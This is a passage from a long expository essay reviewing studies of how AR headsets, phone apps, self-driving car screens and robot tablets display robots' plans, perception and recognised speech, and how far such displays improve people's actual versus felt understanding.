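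Displays also have to remove old graphics at the right moment. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, the software gets no message when the robot reaches its goal, so the display removes the goal arrow once the robot is close enough. If the robot gave up halfway, the arrow would presumably stay. For a robot arm, the display shows a transparent copy of it in the final position and removes the copy after a delay based on the planned movement. If something slowed or stopped the arm, the copy could disappear too early.

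Delays cause a similar problem. If a robot moves at one metre per second and its data arrive half a second late, a marker that should hover above it will be half a metre behind. A line on the floor is affected less, but for half a second after each change of plan it shows the old route.

The headset may also draw the path in the wrong place. If its map is rotated five degrees relative to the robot's, a point five metres away appears about 44 centimetres to one side, which could put the path on the wrong side of a person. This error is harder to spot than a label on the wrong object, because a misplaced path looks like any other path. The viewer notices only when the robot leaves the line, and even then she can't tell whether the robot changed its plan or the line was already misplaced.

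### A drone with right of way

In 2018, Michael Walker, Hooman Hedayati and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder published an early experiment on using augmented reality to show a drone's intended flight path. According to the university's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018), participants moved between six workstations to string beads in a set colour order, and had eight minutes to finish as many strings as possible. The drone used the same stations and had priority, so when it came to a participant's station, the participant had to stop work and, according to Wei's *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (2019), stay at least two metres away. Participants who could predict the drone's next stop could choose another station and lose less time.

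*Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (Szafir, 2019) reports results for 60 participants in five groups of 12. All of them wore headsets, but one group saw no graphics. The p-values compare each of the other groups with that one.

| Display | What the headset drew | Time lost to interruptions | Rated usability, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | The planned flight path, with timers for each arrival and departure | Less (p < 0.001) | 6.96 |
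| Arrow | An arrowhead flying ahead along the drone's future path, with a line behind it | Less (p < 0.001) | 6.67 |
| Eye | A large eyeball in place of the drone, looking towards its next stop | Less (p = 0.003) | 5.83 |
| Minimap | The drone's current position relative to the wearer | No clear difference (p = 0.104) | 4.21 |

The minimap was the only display that showed the drone's state rather than its intended movement, and the only one that did not clearly help, though with 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. The other three displays all saved time, even though the researchers had given the group without graphics a clue to the drone's direction by telling them that it always faced the way it was flying.

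Participants also rated how clearly the drone communicated its intentions. Only the waypoints scored significantly higher than no graphics, though the arrow and the eye also saved people time. A designer relying on these ratings might have discarded two displays that worked. One participant had a good idea of where the drone was heading but said the giant eyeball made them very nervous.

Time lost is a useful measure because people can reduce it only by acting on what they have seen. It doesn't show that they understood anything about the drone beyond its next stop.

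Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) found a similar benefit for a robot arm in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*. According to *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, people were faster and more accurate when a headset drew the arm's planned movement than with conventional 2D displays.

### Phones, headsets and awareness

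A 2026 study by Bowling Green State University and New York University tested a cheaper method, an app for ordinary Android phones. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes the app's three modes. One marks the robot's destination with a pushpin, and another draws its planned route. The third shows a virtual copy of the robot moving through the room, surrounded by a zone where it might hit something.

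The researchers showed 58 people a series of scenarios with these graphics and asked them where the robot was going, which objects were in its way and where it would be safe to stand. The average score was 86.5 per cent. More than 96 per cent of participants said the app improved their understanding of the robot's intentions.

The university's article says that people became significantly better at anticipating the robot, but it gives no score for people without the app and describes no comparison group. The result therefore shows that most people could read the graphics, but not how much they learned from them. The pushpin shows the destination, and people might well have spotted some of the obstacles in a plain camera picture.

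Qu and colleagues gave both of their groups a display. Fifteen people wore a headset that showed the robot dog's next 4.5 metres of travel as red arrows on the floor, with a small map in the corner of their view. Another 15 had the same information on a phone map. The room was a cluttered obstacle course representing a collapsed building. The robot searched for places that needed help, and participants followed it to solve a word puzzle at each one. Three times, the researchers paused the task, blanked the headset and asked six questions about the robot and the surroundings.

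The headset group was better at noticing where the robot was, but not at understanding what it was doing or predicting what it would do next. Most of the evidence for this advantage comes from one question about where the robot was relative to the participant. Thirteen of the 15 headset users answered it correctly, compared with seven of 15 phone users. The paper's chi-squared test gives p = 0.02, while Fisher's exact test gives about 0.05.

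In both groups, people did worse on predictions about the robot than on questions about its location or direction, although both displays showed its planned path. Some of the prediction questions may have been harder. Participants were also walking through an obstacle course, so they may not always have been looking at the path.

The headset didn't make people more aware of their surroundings either, such as a remote-controlled car that crossed their path. Eye tracking showed that headset users spent much less time looking at the map than phone users did, but the researchers conclude that the graphics in the room took up the attention this freed. Headset users were slightly more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 against 2.5 out of 5, p = 0.09), but they did not notice more.

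A researcher steered the robot by hand along a fixed route, so the arrows showed that route rather than the robot's own decisions. The study did not test how people cope when a robot replans.

### What the robot can see

A displayed path does not show what the robot could have missed while planning it. People can see across more than 180 degrees, but the humanoid robot Pepper's camera covers only 54.4 degrees. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* tested whether graphics could correct the belief that a robot sees as widely as a person does.

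Participants assembled a model aeroplane and needed four objects from a table in front of Pepper. They asked Pepper to hand over each object they thought it could see, and said they would fetch the others themselves. Each participant made one of these guesses with no graphics, one with each of the two eye designs and one with one of the two table designs. The counts in the results table are calculated from the printed percentages.

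| What the headset added | Correct guesses | Confidence, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 of 41 (66%) | 5.7 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 5.6 |
| Small blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 5.3 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.2 |
| Blocks on the table, at the edges of the view | 19 of 20 (95%) | 5.9 |

Without graphics, people did little better than if they had assumed that Pepper could see everything. That assumption would have been right about 62 per cent of the time, because two of the objects were always in view, one never was, and one was in view half the time.

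The blocks on the table probably did best because they showed directly which objects were out of view. With the eye designs, people had to imagine where the view ended. The improvement from 66 to 95 per cent is large, but the researchers compared each design with chance, not with having no graphics, so it is less certain that the weaker designs helped. Everyone also saw the table designs last, after making three guesses, though nobody told them whether those guesses were right.

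The graphics did not measurably change people's confidence. The four people who guessed wrong with the long panels rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average. The panels were supposed to represent barriers to Pepper's view, but a see-through headset can't hide a real object behind a virtual one, so people could see the tools through the panels. Some took the panels for beams of vision and concluded that Pepper could see exactly the objects it could not.

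### Showing what the robot reacted to

de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, tried to show the reasons for a robot's movements. In virtual reality, 24 people watched a simulated robot drive towards a goal past five objects. A neural network controlled the robot, using only 15 distance readings from a laser scanner and the position of the goal.

For each distance reading dᵢ, a program calculated how strongly a small change in it would affect the robot's forward speed v:

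gᵢ = |∂v / ∂dᵢ|

At each moment, the program rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. It gave each object the highest score among the laser readings that hit it, and drew thicker white outlines around objects with higher scores. Similar calculations produce some of the heat maps for game-playing networks.

Participants saw the robot with outlines, with its laser rays, with both and with neither. In each trial, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and participants then ranked the objects by their importance to the robot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without (p < 0.001). Ignoring ties, this means they put about 76 per cent of pairs of objects in the right order with outlines and 71 per cent without. The researchers suggest that, without outlines, people may have chosen objects close to the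 robot or in front of it.

Drawing the laser rays did not significantly improve the rankings (p = 0.66). The rays show what the scanner can reach, which the ranking task did not test. Drawing them did raise people's ratings of how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's processing from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7, as much as the outlines did. Neither graphic significantly changed trust.

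The researchers used the same scores to draw the outlines and to define the correct ranking, so the display showed people the answer. This makes the gain from the outlines less impressive, and people's rankings were still far from perfect. The experiment also can't show whether the scores explained the network's decisions well. The scores covered only forward speed, so an object that made the robot turn could still have a thin outline. The rescaling also gave the highest-scoring reading a 1 even when no object affected the speed much.

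### A path that bends around a man

Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor towards the lift, and a man is standing in its way. A visitor holds up her phone, which shows the robot's planned path drawn on the floor. The path bends to the left of the man and then returns to the middle of the corridor.

If the robot keeps to this plan, she can now predict several things:

- It will pass the man on the left, and the drawing shows roughly how much room it will leave him.
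- It will not come near the bench where she is sitting.
- It will continue towards the lift after passing him.

The drawing leaves other questions open:

- **Did the robot recognise a person?** It may have detected only an obstacle. The network in the virtual-reality study received nothing but distances and a goal, so it had no direct way to tell a man from a laundry trolley of the same width.
- **Did the man cause the bend?** A wet-floor sign behind him, or an obstacle left on the map from that morning, could produce the same line.
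- **What will it do if he steps to the left?** It might stop, replan or notice him too late. The line shows only the current plan.
- **What has it not seen?** A child coming out of a side door may be outside its field of view.

She can check some of this by watching. If the man walks off and the line straightens at once, he was probably the cause. If the line later bends the same way around a trolley, she still won't know whether the robot can tell people from objects, because it may recognise people but give them no extra room.

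### Intentions are easier to check than reasons

The visitor can check the drawn path by watching where the robot goes. An outline around the man would show that he had affected a calculation that she could not observe. De Heuvel and colleagues also had no independent record of the reasons for the network's decisions.

The evidence that intentions are also easier to understand is weaker. The drone's waypoints and arrow helped people who had watched at most a 60-second video, whereas viewers of the cup lessons needed an explanation before the display helped them. But the tasks differed, and none of the studies here compared a drawing of a robot's intentions with one of its reasons for the same robot. The misread panels also show that a drawing in the right place can still mislead people.

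Watching a robot follow its drawn path confirms only that the display predicted its movement correctly. The delivery robot might follow its path for a month while treating every person as furniture. That would do no harm until someone moved in a way furniture doesn't, and by then the staff might trust the robot around patients because its drawn paths had always been accurate. A viewer standing on the path also can't safely wait to see whether the robot follows it.

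Displays can also show a robot's goal, which people can check over minutes rather than seconds. In the interview, Szafir gives the example of a worker who knows that a robot is packing boxes and so can start moving the packed ones. A drawn route would not have shown the worker that the robot was packing boxes.

Visitors can also partly check some of the robot's reasons. If the robot's software distinguishes people from objects, the phone could show "person" or "obstacle" beside the bend in the robot's planned path. The visitor could not see how the robot chose the label, but she would notice if it labelled a laundry trolley "person".

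## The passenger's screen in a self-driving car

Some self-driving cars already have a screen that shows passengers the people and vehicles around the car. These screens are probably the kind of live display that most lay people will see. The viewer in a robotaxi is only a passenger, but in a car with driver assistance she is still responsible for the driving, and the screen may influence whether she intervenes.

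### What the companies put on the screen

Waymo (2019), which runs a robotaxi service, describes a passenger screen that always shows a simplified view of what the car's sensors detect. Messages can also appear, such as "yielding to pedestrians" when the car waits longer than usual, and passengers can find those pedestrians in the picture. In an article from Google Design, Waymo's designers say they draw people realistically because riders care most about whether the car has detected other people. A green path shows where the car is going. The designers chose muted colours after a brighter version felt intrusive in tests.

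Journalists described earlier versions of the screen. Fortune (2017) reported that it showed pedestrians, vehicles and objects in the road, but showed trees and buildings only about every five seconds. Claims Journal (2017) noted that nearby cars lit up if they were relevant, and that the words "waiting for intersection to clear" appeared before a turn. Its reporter took the lit cars as reassurance that the system understands which ones to track. Built In's *Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design* calls the animated street, with its cars, stoplights and pedestrians, a simulation of what the car "sees". Both are outsiders' interpretations. Waymo makes the more modest claim that the screen gives a simplified view of sensor activity, which may not include everything the car reacts to.

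The newest version is for the Ojai, a purpose-built ride-hailing vehicle. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) announces the first major redesign in years, with three screens whose content depends on where people sit. A Calm Mode dims the screen and shows very little trip information. The announcement does not mention whether the street view and the green path remain. Riders can also ask a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini about the journey and about Waymo, but it has no access to real-time driving data and therefore no direct information about why the car has just braked.

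Tesla's screen is for a driver who has to supervise the car. According to Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the screen shows the road and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs. Highlighted objects are "priorities" that the system is actively controlling for. Blue arrows appear in the lane when the car slows for traffic ahead, and on highways a message announces actions such as lane changes. An older edition of the page also describes a blue line for the driving path, which the newer edition omits.

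Tesla cautions that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, and that the car uses camera data the screen may not show. An empty patch of screen therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the car has detected nothing there. Prediction was the best test of understanding in the robot experiments, but Tesla warns drivers never to predict when or where the car will stop, because its behaviour may appear inconsistent to them.

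### Saying how the car acts, or why

An early driving experiment used spoken messages instead of a picture. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They controlled the car themselves, except when it braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard no message. Just before the car braked, the other groups heard how it was acting ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead") or both.

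Students who heard the reason gave the car a higher total rating on words such as "intelligent" and "reliable" (24.3 out of 40, against 21.4; p < 0.05). The researchers treat this score as a measure of trust. Students who heard only "Car is braking" went over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. The researchers suggest that hearing only the announcement made drivers feel the car had taken over responsibility, so they steered less carefully.

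The driving result is weaker than it looks. It was the only significant one among six measures of safe driving, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing six. Hearing the reason alone made no difference compared with hearing nothing, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons improve driving over silence. The paper also concludes that hearing both messages made drivers anxious. According to its method section, higher scores mean better feelings, yet the group that supposedly felt worst has the higher printed score (15.6 against 11.8). The paper probably gives the scores as they were before being reversed, but a reader can't be sure.

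The study measured the students' feelings, driving errors and opinions of the car. Nobody asked them to explain or predict the braking, although the paper's subtitle mentions driver understanding.

Later work supports giving messages early and keeping them short. DBusiness reports a University of Michigan finding that explanations raised trust only if people received them before the car acted. A Stanford dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, tested voice alerts in a simulator and a visual display in a real car on public roads. Advance alerts of both kinds eased anxiety and increased trust, but too much information overwhelmed drivers.

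### Colouring in what the car detects

In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, used it to colour in road users and signs, as if on the car's windscreen, and tested the display in two online studies. In one, 32 people watched clips of a simulated ride in which every object was coloured correctly. In the other, 41 people watched three and a half minutes of real city traffic, coloured by a network that made mistakes.

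| Study and measure | No colouring | Coloured road users and signs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ride, self-rated awareness | 16.3 | 19.6 (significant) |
| Simulated ride, trust | 4.29 | 5.17 (p = 0.051) |
| Real traffic, self-rated awareness | 16.6 | 21.0 (p = 0.002) |
| Real traffic, trust | 3.31 | 3.32 (no clear difference) |

Awareness here means people's own rating of how well they understood the traffic situation, so it is closer to subjective than to objective understanding. In the simulated study, people also answered one kind of question that had a correct answer, about how far away the car could detect objects. None of the displays significantly changed their estimates.

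The network's mistakes made the colours flicker, and the researchers left the flicker in so that viewers could judge the car's abilities. This worked for one viewer, who wrote that the colouring revealed how bad the recognition still was, and that without it they had trusted the car too much. But on average, viewers rated the car's recognition of objects higher with the flawed colouring than with none. Apparently, some correct detections impressed people more than the errors put them off.

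A display may also raise trust whatever its design. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared four designs in virtual reality with 20 people. All four raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, but they differed little from each other. A study this small could easily miss differences between designs, but the result is consistent with the diet app findings, where empty explanations raised trust almost as much as fuller ones.

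The part of the car's processing that the display shows may matter more. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), a three-day study with 74 people, cites earlier work in which drawing the car's planned path raised trust, while drawing the predicted paths of other road users increased viewers' mental effort. Displays of predictions also got the worst ratings of those compared in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022). People who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities.

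### When passengers notice the errors

People might get used to a display that makes mistakes, or lose patience with it. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, had 50 people in the United States watch an eight-minute city drive each morning and evening for three days. Coloured overlays marked vehicles, people and signs, and an icon above each pedestrian showed a prediction of whether they would cross. The networks behind the overlays made real errors, marking a statue as a person and, at night, lights as signs.

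Trust rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 between the first and third days, and perceived safety rose from 0.9 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3. Self-rated awareness of the situation did not change. The researchers credit the repeated display of uncertainty, but everyone saw the overlays, so people may simply have relaxed after several smooth rides. The study also cannot show that the extra trust was justified, because the videos involved no automated car whose reliability could be compared with people's trust. Of the 25 people who wrote comments, ten complained about incorrect or unstable overlays, and four wanted more information about what the car was going to do.

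*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hiding the car's errors would make passengers more comfortable. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each while a voice explained the car's actions. On one ride the voice concealed any errors by using vague words, such as "vehicle" for everything from a bicycle to a car. On the other two it used specific words, so passengers could hear errors such as the car confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist. Ratings are from 1 to 7.

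| Explanations during the ride | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

People did not feel safer with the vague voice than with the specific voice that made a single error, so a company with a reliable car would do little for passengers' comfort by hiding the occasional mistake. When half the explanations were wrong, people were clearly more anxious than on either other ride. Their wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the one with many errors (p = 0.017).

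All three ratings measure comfort. The vague voice is the worst of the three for calibrated trust, because it would sound the same in a car that misidentified half of what it detected. The passengers' anxiety about the many errors was reasonable, although the errors never affected the driving in this simulator.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues found the same reaction in a larger simulated driving study with 232 people, described in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024). The conference version (2025) reports that errors in the car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it, less satisfied with the explanations and less confident in the car. Participants also rated its driving ability lower, although the driving was identical.

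None of these studies tested whether passengers could predict the car better. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Omeiza and others that included a prediction task. Explanations of causes helped people predict the car's actions but did not directly raise trust, another case in which objective understanding and trust did not rise together.

In the three studies with errors, the car drove the same way even when the display or voice was wrong, so passengers who took a wrong label as a sign of bad driving were mistaken. In a real car, they might be right, depending on how the software produces the label.

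### Where the drawn objects come from

Engineers can build a self-driving car's software as a chain of separate modules. Its main steps are what Jansen and colleagues call detection, prediction and planning.

1. Detection software turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed.
2. Prediction software estimates where each object will go.
3. A planner chooses a path and a speed that keep the car clear of those places.
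4. Control software turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

Suppose the list contains a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The same entry makes the screen draw a figure and the planner brake. If the detection software misses her, she is missing from both the screen and the planner's input. An empty screen would then be a useful warning that the car is about to drive as though nobody were there. The drawn objects are part of the data that determines how the car drives, much as R5's boxes show the plan that moves the robot. However, designers can leave out things that the planner uses. Waymo's early screen, for example, omitted buildings most of the time.

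In an end-to-end system, engineers instead train one network to go from camera images to a path or a steering command, often by imitating recorded human driving. The network turns the image x into a long row of internal numbers z, and then turns z into the driving command a:

z = f(x), a = g(z)

The numbers in z may carry information about the pedestrian, but the network needs no list with an entry called "pedestrian". If engineers want a picture for the screen, they can add a second output o and train it on images in which people have labelled the objects:

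o = h(z)

The screen draws o, while the car drives by a. The formula for a doesn't contain o, so the drawn objects don't influence the steering. Engineers train g to drive well and h to match the labels, but this training doesn't penalise disagreement between the two unless the engineers add a rule for it. The outputs will often agree because both depend on z. But h may miss a child that g brakes for, or draw a child that g ignores. The second error is more dangerous when a driver is supervising, because the driver sees the child on the screen and assumes that the car will stop.

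In an intermediate design, a network could compute a from both z and o, so that the drawn objects affect the driving without determining it. Developers, unlike passengers, could check how much the objects matter by deleting the pedestrian from o and seeing whether the command changes. If o were a purely separate output, the command would stay the same.

The planned path is simpler to show. If the network outputs a path that the car then follows, the screen can draw that path faithfully even in an end-to-end system. Passengers can check it against the car's movement, as they could with a path drawn on the floor, but it doesn't tell them why the network produced that path.

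Tesla states that its system builds a model of the car's surroundings from camera input, and that its computer runs neural networks and makes decisions. This could describe a modular system, an end-to-end one or a mixture. Tesla's warning about the picture is the clearest public sign that its screen and its driving can use different information. But a modular car with a tidied-up screen would need the same warning, so the warning does not show which design Tesla uses. Waymo does not explain whether its planner works from the objects on the passenger screen. From these public descriptions, outsiders cannot tell how closely either picture is connected to the driving.

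### The car brakes for an empty road

Suppose a car brakes sharply on a city street while the screen shows a clear lane ahead and no message. Several quite different events could cause this.

| What may have happened | Was braking right? |
|---|---|
| The car detected a crate in the lane, but the screen has no symbol for crates | Yes |
| It detected a cyclist with too little certainty for the screen, but enough for the planner | Yes |
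| The software predicted that a pedestrian on the pavement would step out | Possibly |
| It classed a shadow as an obstacle, then dropped it before the screen changed | No |
| It was following an outdated map with a stop line that no longer exists | No |
| In an end-to-end car, the driving output responded to something that the display output missed | Depends on what it was |

The passenger can rule out some other causes. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, an older manual page, warns that the car may stop even at green lights, but the screen first shows a message that the car will slow down and a red line where it will stop. According to the current manual, an alert appears and a chime sounds if emergency braking switches off Full Self-Driving. If the passenger sees none of these signals and hears no chime, both causes are less likely.

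The passenger can also look out of the window. If she sees a crate in the road that isn't on the screen, she knows that the car was right to brake, but not whether the detection software recognised the crate and the screen left it out. If the road looks empty, she may decide that the car detected something that wasn't there, though its cameras might have picked up a cyclist she can't see from her seat. Riding the same route again would help a little. If the car braked in the same place every morning, that would suggest the cause was the map or a recurring shadow.

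If the passenger learns to treat an empty screen as harmless, she may also ignore it when the car really has missed something. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied such silent failures with 48 people in a driving simulator. In a silent failure, the system's internal picture no longer matches the road, but the car keeps driving and doesn't ask the driver to take over. A mismatch between the screen and the road is a clue that the passenger should intervene if the screen draws that internal picture, but it may mean nothing if the screen draws a separate output.

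A message such as "Slowing for object in lane" would help the passenger, provided that it came from the planner. In an end-to-end car, the message would have to come from another output, which is also a problem for driving models that give their reasons in words. A simpler message, "Braking, cause not shown", would avoid this problem. It could appear whenever the car brakes hard and nothing in the picture could explain why. Software could do this for any driving system by comparing the braking command with the objects drawn on the screen. The passenger still wouldn't know the cause, but she would know not to treat an empty lane on the screen as evidence that the road was clear.

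## Robots in homes, care centres and public places

Nurses who share a ward with a robot see it on every shift, whereas a taxi passenger may look at the car's screen for ten minutes and not see it again for a month. Repeated contact gives the nurses time to work out how the robot behaves, but also time to get used to a wrong idea of it. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham and Theodorou, 2017) describes a 2006 study of a hospital in the United States where nurses kept asking whether the robot was supposed to act as it did or whether they had done something wrong. Some mistook its normal behaviour for errors.

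Researchers have rarely followed people for long enough to see whether such confusion clears up. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of blind people using a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks, notes that very few studies of assistive robots follow their users over time.

### Five weeks on a ward

The patrolling robot that Gebellí and colleagues studied worked around the clock for five weeks in a rehabilitation unit with mostly elderly patients. It entered patients' rooms more than 7,600 times. When it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open, it sent an alert to the phones of all staff on duty.

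The robot's live display was very simple. A screen on its chest and lights on its base showed its status, such as patrolling, idle or low on battery. The phones showed each alert with a picture from the robot's camera, and an "explain me more" button opened a prepared explanation for that type of alert. All participants had all of these features, so the study cannot show the effect of any of them. It does show how people's understanding of a robot develops when it always displays its state but gives its reasons only on request.

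Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part. They answered the same questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, straight after it and then once a week, but because of holidays and shifts, only about 15 answered each time. The researchers distinguished between questions whose answers a person could have learned and those they could only guess. A person could learn an answer from the tutorial, by working near the robot or by pressing the button.

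In the table, felt understanding is the staff's own rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Guessing would get about 20 per cent of the answers right.

| Period | Questions | Felt understanding | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial | Covered in the tutorial | 0.14 to 0.53 | 13% to 42% |
| Before and after the tutorial | Not covered | 0.16 to 0.41 | 24% to 30% |
| First week and after a month or more | Answer available | 0.36 to 0.58 | 30% to 37% |
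| First week and after a month or more | Answer not available | 0.27 to 0.45 | 20% to 17% |

The tutorial taught staff about the topics it covered. It also made them much more confident about other topics (p < 0.001), although their answers on those hardly improved (p = 0.37). A month on the ward seems to have had a similar effect, but none of the changes in that time was statistically significant. That is hard to reconcile with the effect sizes the paper reports for the two rises in confidence, which would normally be significant in groups of 23 and 28.

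Perceived and actual understanding diverged most clearly with time logged in to the robot's app. People with more hours felt that they understood the robot better, even on questions whose answers they had had no chance to learn (r = 0.30), but they answered fewer of those questions correctly (r = −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot did some things in unexpected ways and that nothing corrected the staff's natural assumptions. Many people who were fairly sure of an answer also said that they had guessed it.

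These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They were calculated as if 67 different people had filled in the 67 questionnaires, but at most 31 people did. The questionnaire also had only six questions, and two of them, as printed, ask almost the same thing about the same button.

One of the questions was how the robot detects a closed door. It infers that a door is closed when it finds no path into the room. If a laundry trolley blocked an open doorway, the robot would probably report a closed door. A nurse who assumed that it recognises doors by sight would then find the door open and decide that the robot was faulty. Its chest screen would have shown "patrolling" the whole time, which would have been accurate but would not have helped her. She could have pressed the button for an explanation, but only if she suspected that the alert needed one.

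The researchers made explanations optional to avoid overwhelming busy staff, and *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a hospital robot whose explanations are also optional. A simple improvement would be to change the alert itself from "Closed door" to "No way into room 12, door may be closed". This would take only slightly longer to read, and the nurse would learn something about the robot each time.

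### A robot at work in another room

People at home may not see the robot while it works. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) had 30 adults ask for water, a snack or fruit, which Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, fetched from another room. Each person did this under two conditions, in random order. In one, they learned nothing about the robot's progress unless the task failed completely. In the other, the humanoid robot Pepper stayed with them, announced what Stretch was doing and showed its progress on a tablet.

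Stretch's software reported seven states: idle, navigating, searching, grasping, failed, recovering and delivering. It sent reports only at milestones, such as a completed grasp, so Pepper, unlike the muttering robot, had time to announce every report. The reports were faithful because they came from the program that ran the task. However, they left out why a grasp had failed, and they would have omitted any failure the software did not detect.

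| Measure | Progress hidden | Progress reported by Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood what the system was doing, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Felt that it was reliable and that they were in control | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Felt engaged and accompanied | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Share of the time spent facing something relevant to the task | 16% | 85% |
| Time to get the task started | 33 s | 50 s |
| Total time | 196 s | 187 s |
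| Successful deliveries | 87% | 90% |

All the ratings rose significantly, and 83 per cent of people preferred to have the reports. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system became more trustworthy, but they had no separate measure of trust. The closest is the second row, which combines reliability with a sense of control. They also measured only whether people felt they understood the robot better, not whether they did, and the hospital results show how much felt and actual understanding can differ.

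With Pepper in the room, people may have felt more in control because they were asked for permission before Stretch retried a failed grasp. When progress was hidden, Stretch retried without asking. People with Pepper therefore had both more control and more information, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Task performance did not clearly change. The confirmations at the start added about 16 seconds, but the rest of the task took 25 seconds less, perhaps because Stretch needed fewer attempts to grasp things. A progress display can't improve a robot's grip, so this reduction was probably due to chance. Without it, the version with Pepper would have been slower overall.

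Zhao and colleagues count the rise in attention as a benefit, but someone who sends a robot for a glass of water may want to do something else in the meantime. Participants could do that when the robot's progress was hidden, but when Pepper talked to them, they spent most of the two minutes following its errand. The talking would be worthwhile from a robot that often needs help, but otherwise a nuisance. A version that speaks only when something goes wrong might keep most of the benefit, but the researchers did not test one.

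### A robot that shows what it recognised

Pepper can also display its own processing. By default, its tablet shows the words its speech recognition has just produced. Damien Rudaz and Christian Licoppe studied the effect of this in *Should robots display what they hear?*, using videos from a large science museum in Paris. In 100 of the recordings, visitors came across the robot in the hall. In another 108, people talked to it in a room in the museum, and one person in each group wore eye-tracking glasses. The tablet stayed blank for about half of these groups.

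The Pepper robot treated any pause of a fifth of a second as the end of a sentence. It then showed the recognised words for three seconds while it replied. A simple chatbot used only those words to choose a reply from prepared answers, so the display showed the chatbot's entire input, but not how it matched the words to an answer.

When the tablet displayed words, people looked at them more than at the robot. The researchers measured where each person looked during the three seconds after each of their first 20 remarks, a total of one minute per person, with 22 people in each condition. With the words on display, people spent 27 seconds looking at that part of the tablet and 18 seconds looking at the robot's head and body. With a blank tablet, they spent 6 seconds looking at the same area and 38 seconds looking at the robot.

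The display also changed how people spoke to the robot. In one recording, a woman asked Pepper to look up, and it declined. She took this as a refusal and told her companion that the robot scared her. He had read the tablet and pointed out that Pepper had recognised "laver" (to clean) instead of "lever" (to raise). She checked that she had understood him, then repeated her request, stressing "lever".

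In another, a woman asked whether she could shake Pepper's hand. The robot moved its arms, and she tried to take the closed hand it offered. She treated the gesture as a clumsy handshake until her companion told her that the robot had understood "close the hand", which made it a mistake.

People referred to the words on the tablet in 23 of the 54 recorded conversations with the display, and in nine of them they used the words to reinterpret something the robot had already done. The researchers found no conversation with a blank tablet in which people needed to know exactly what the robot had recognised before they could continue.

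Rudaz and Licoppe warn designers against always showing the words a robot thinks it has heard. Human conversation tolerates a good deal of mishearing, and people often nod or say "oh" at something they did not catch. A robot that displays its errors on its chest can't cover them up in this way, so exchanges that would otherwise have gone well enough fail. They suggest showing the words only when the software is unsure of them, or only after names and dates, which people also tend to repeat back to each other.

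The researchers' caution makes sense if the aim is a smooth conversation, but both recordings count in favour of the display if the aim is to understand the robot. The women wrongly believed that Pepper had refused to look up and that it had offered to shake hands, until someone read them the tablet. The researchers did not measure understanding, and they chose these two recordings because they were especially clear, so we cannot tell how often the display corrected a false belief. Still, many visitors made good use of the words on the tablet without being told what they meant.

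### Why openness might spoil a companion

A robot that bluffs its way through a conversation is more pleasant company than one that advertises its mistakes. Wortham and Theodorou take this kind of worry much further. They ask whether a companion robot could remain useful at all if its owner could see how it works. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A companion robot is useful to the extent that its owner accepts it as a companion.
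2. The owner's sense of companionship depends on how much agency they attribute to the robot.
3. People value a companion because it has interests of its own. If a creature that looks after itself chooses to spend time with us, we must matter to it.
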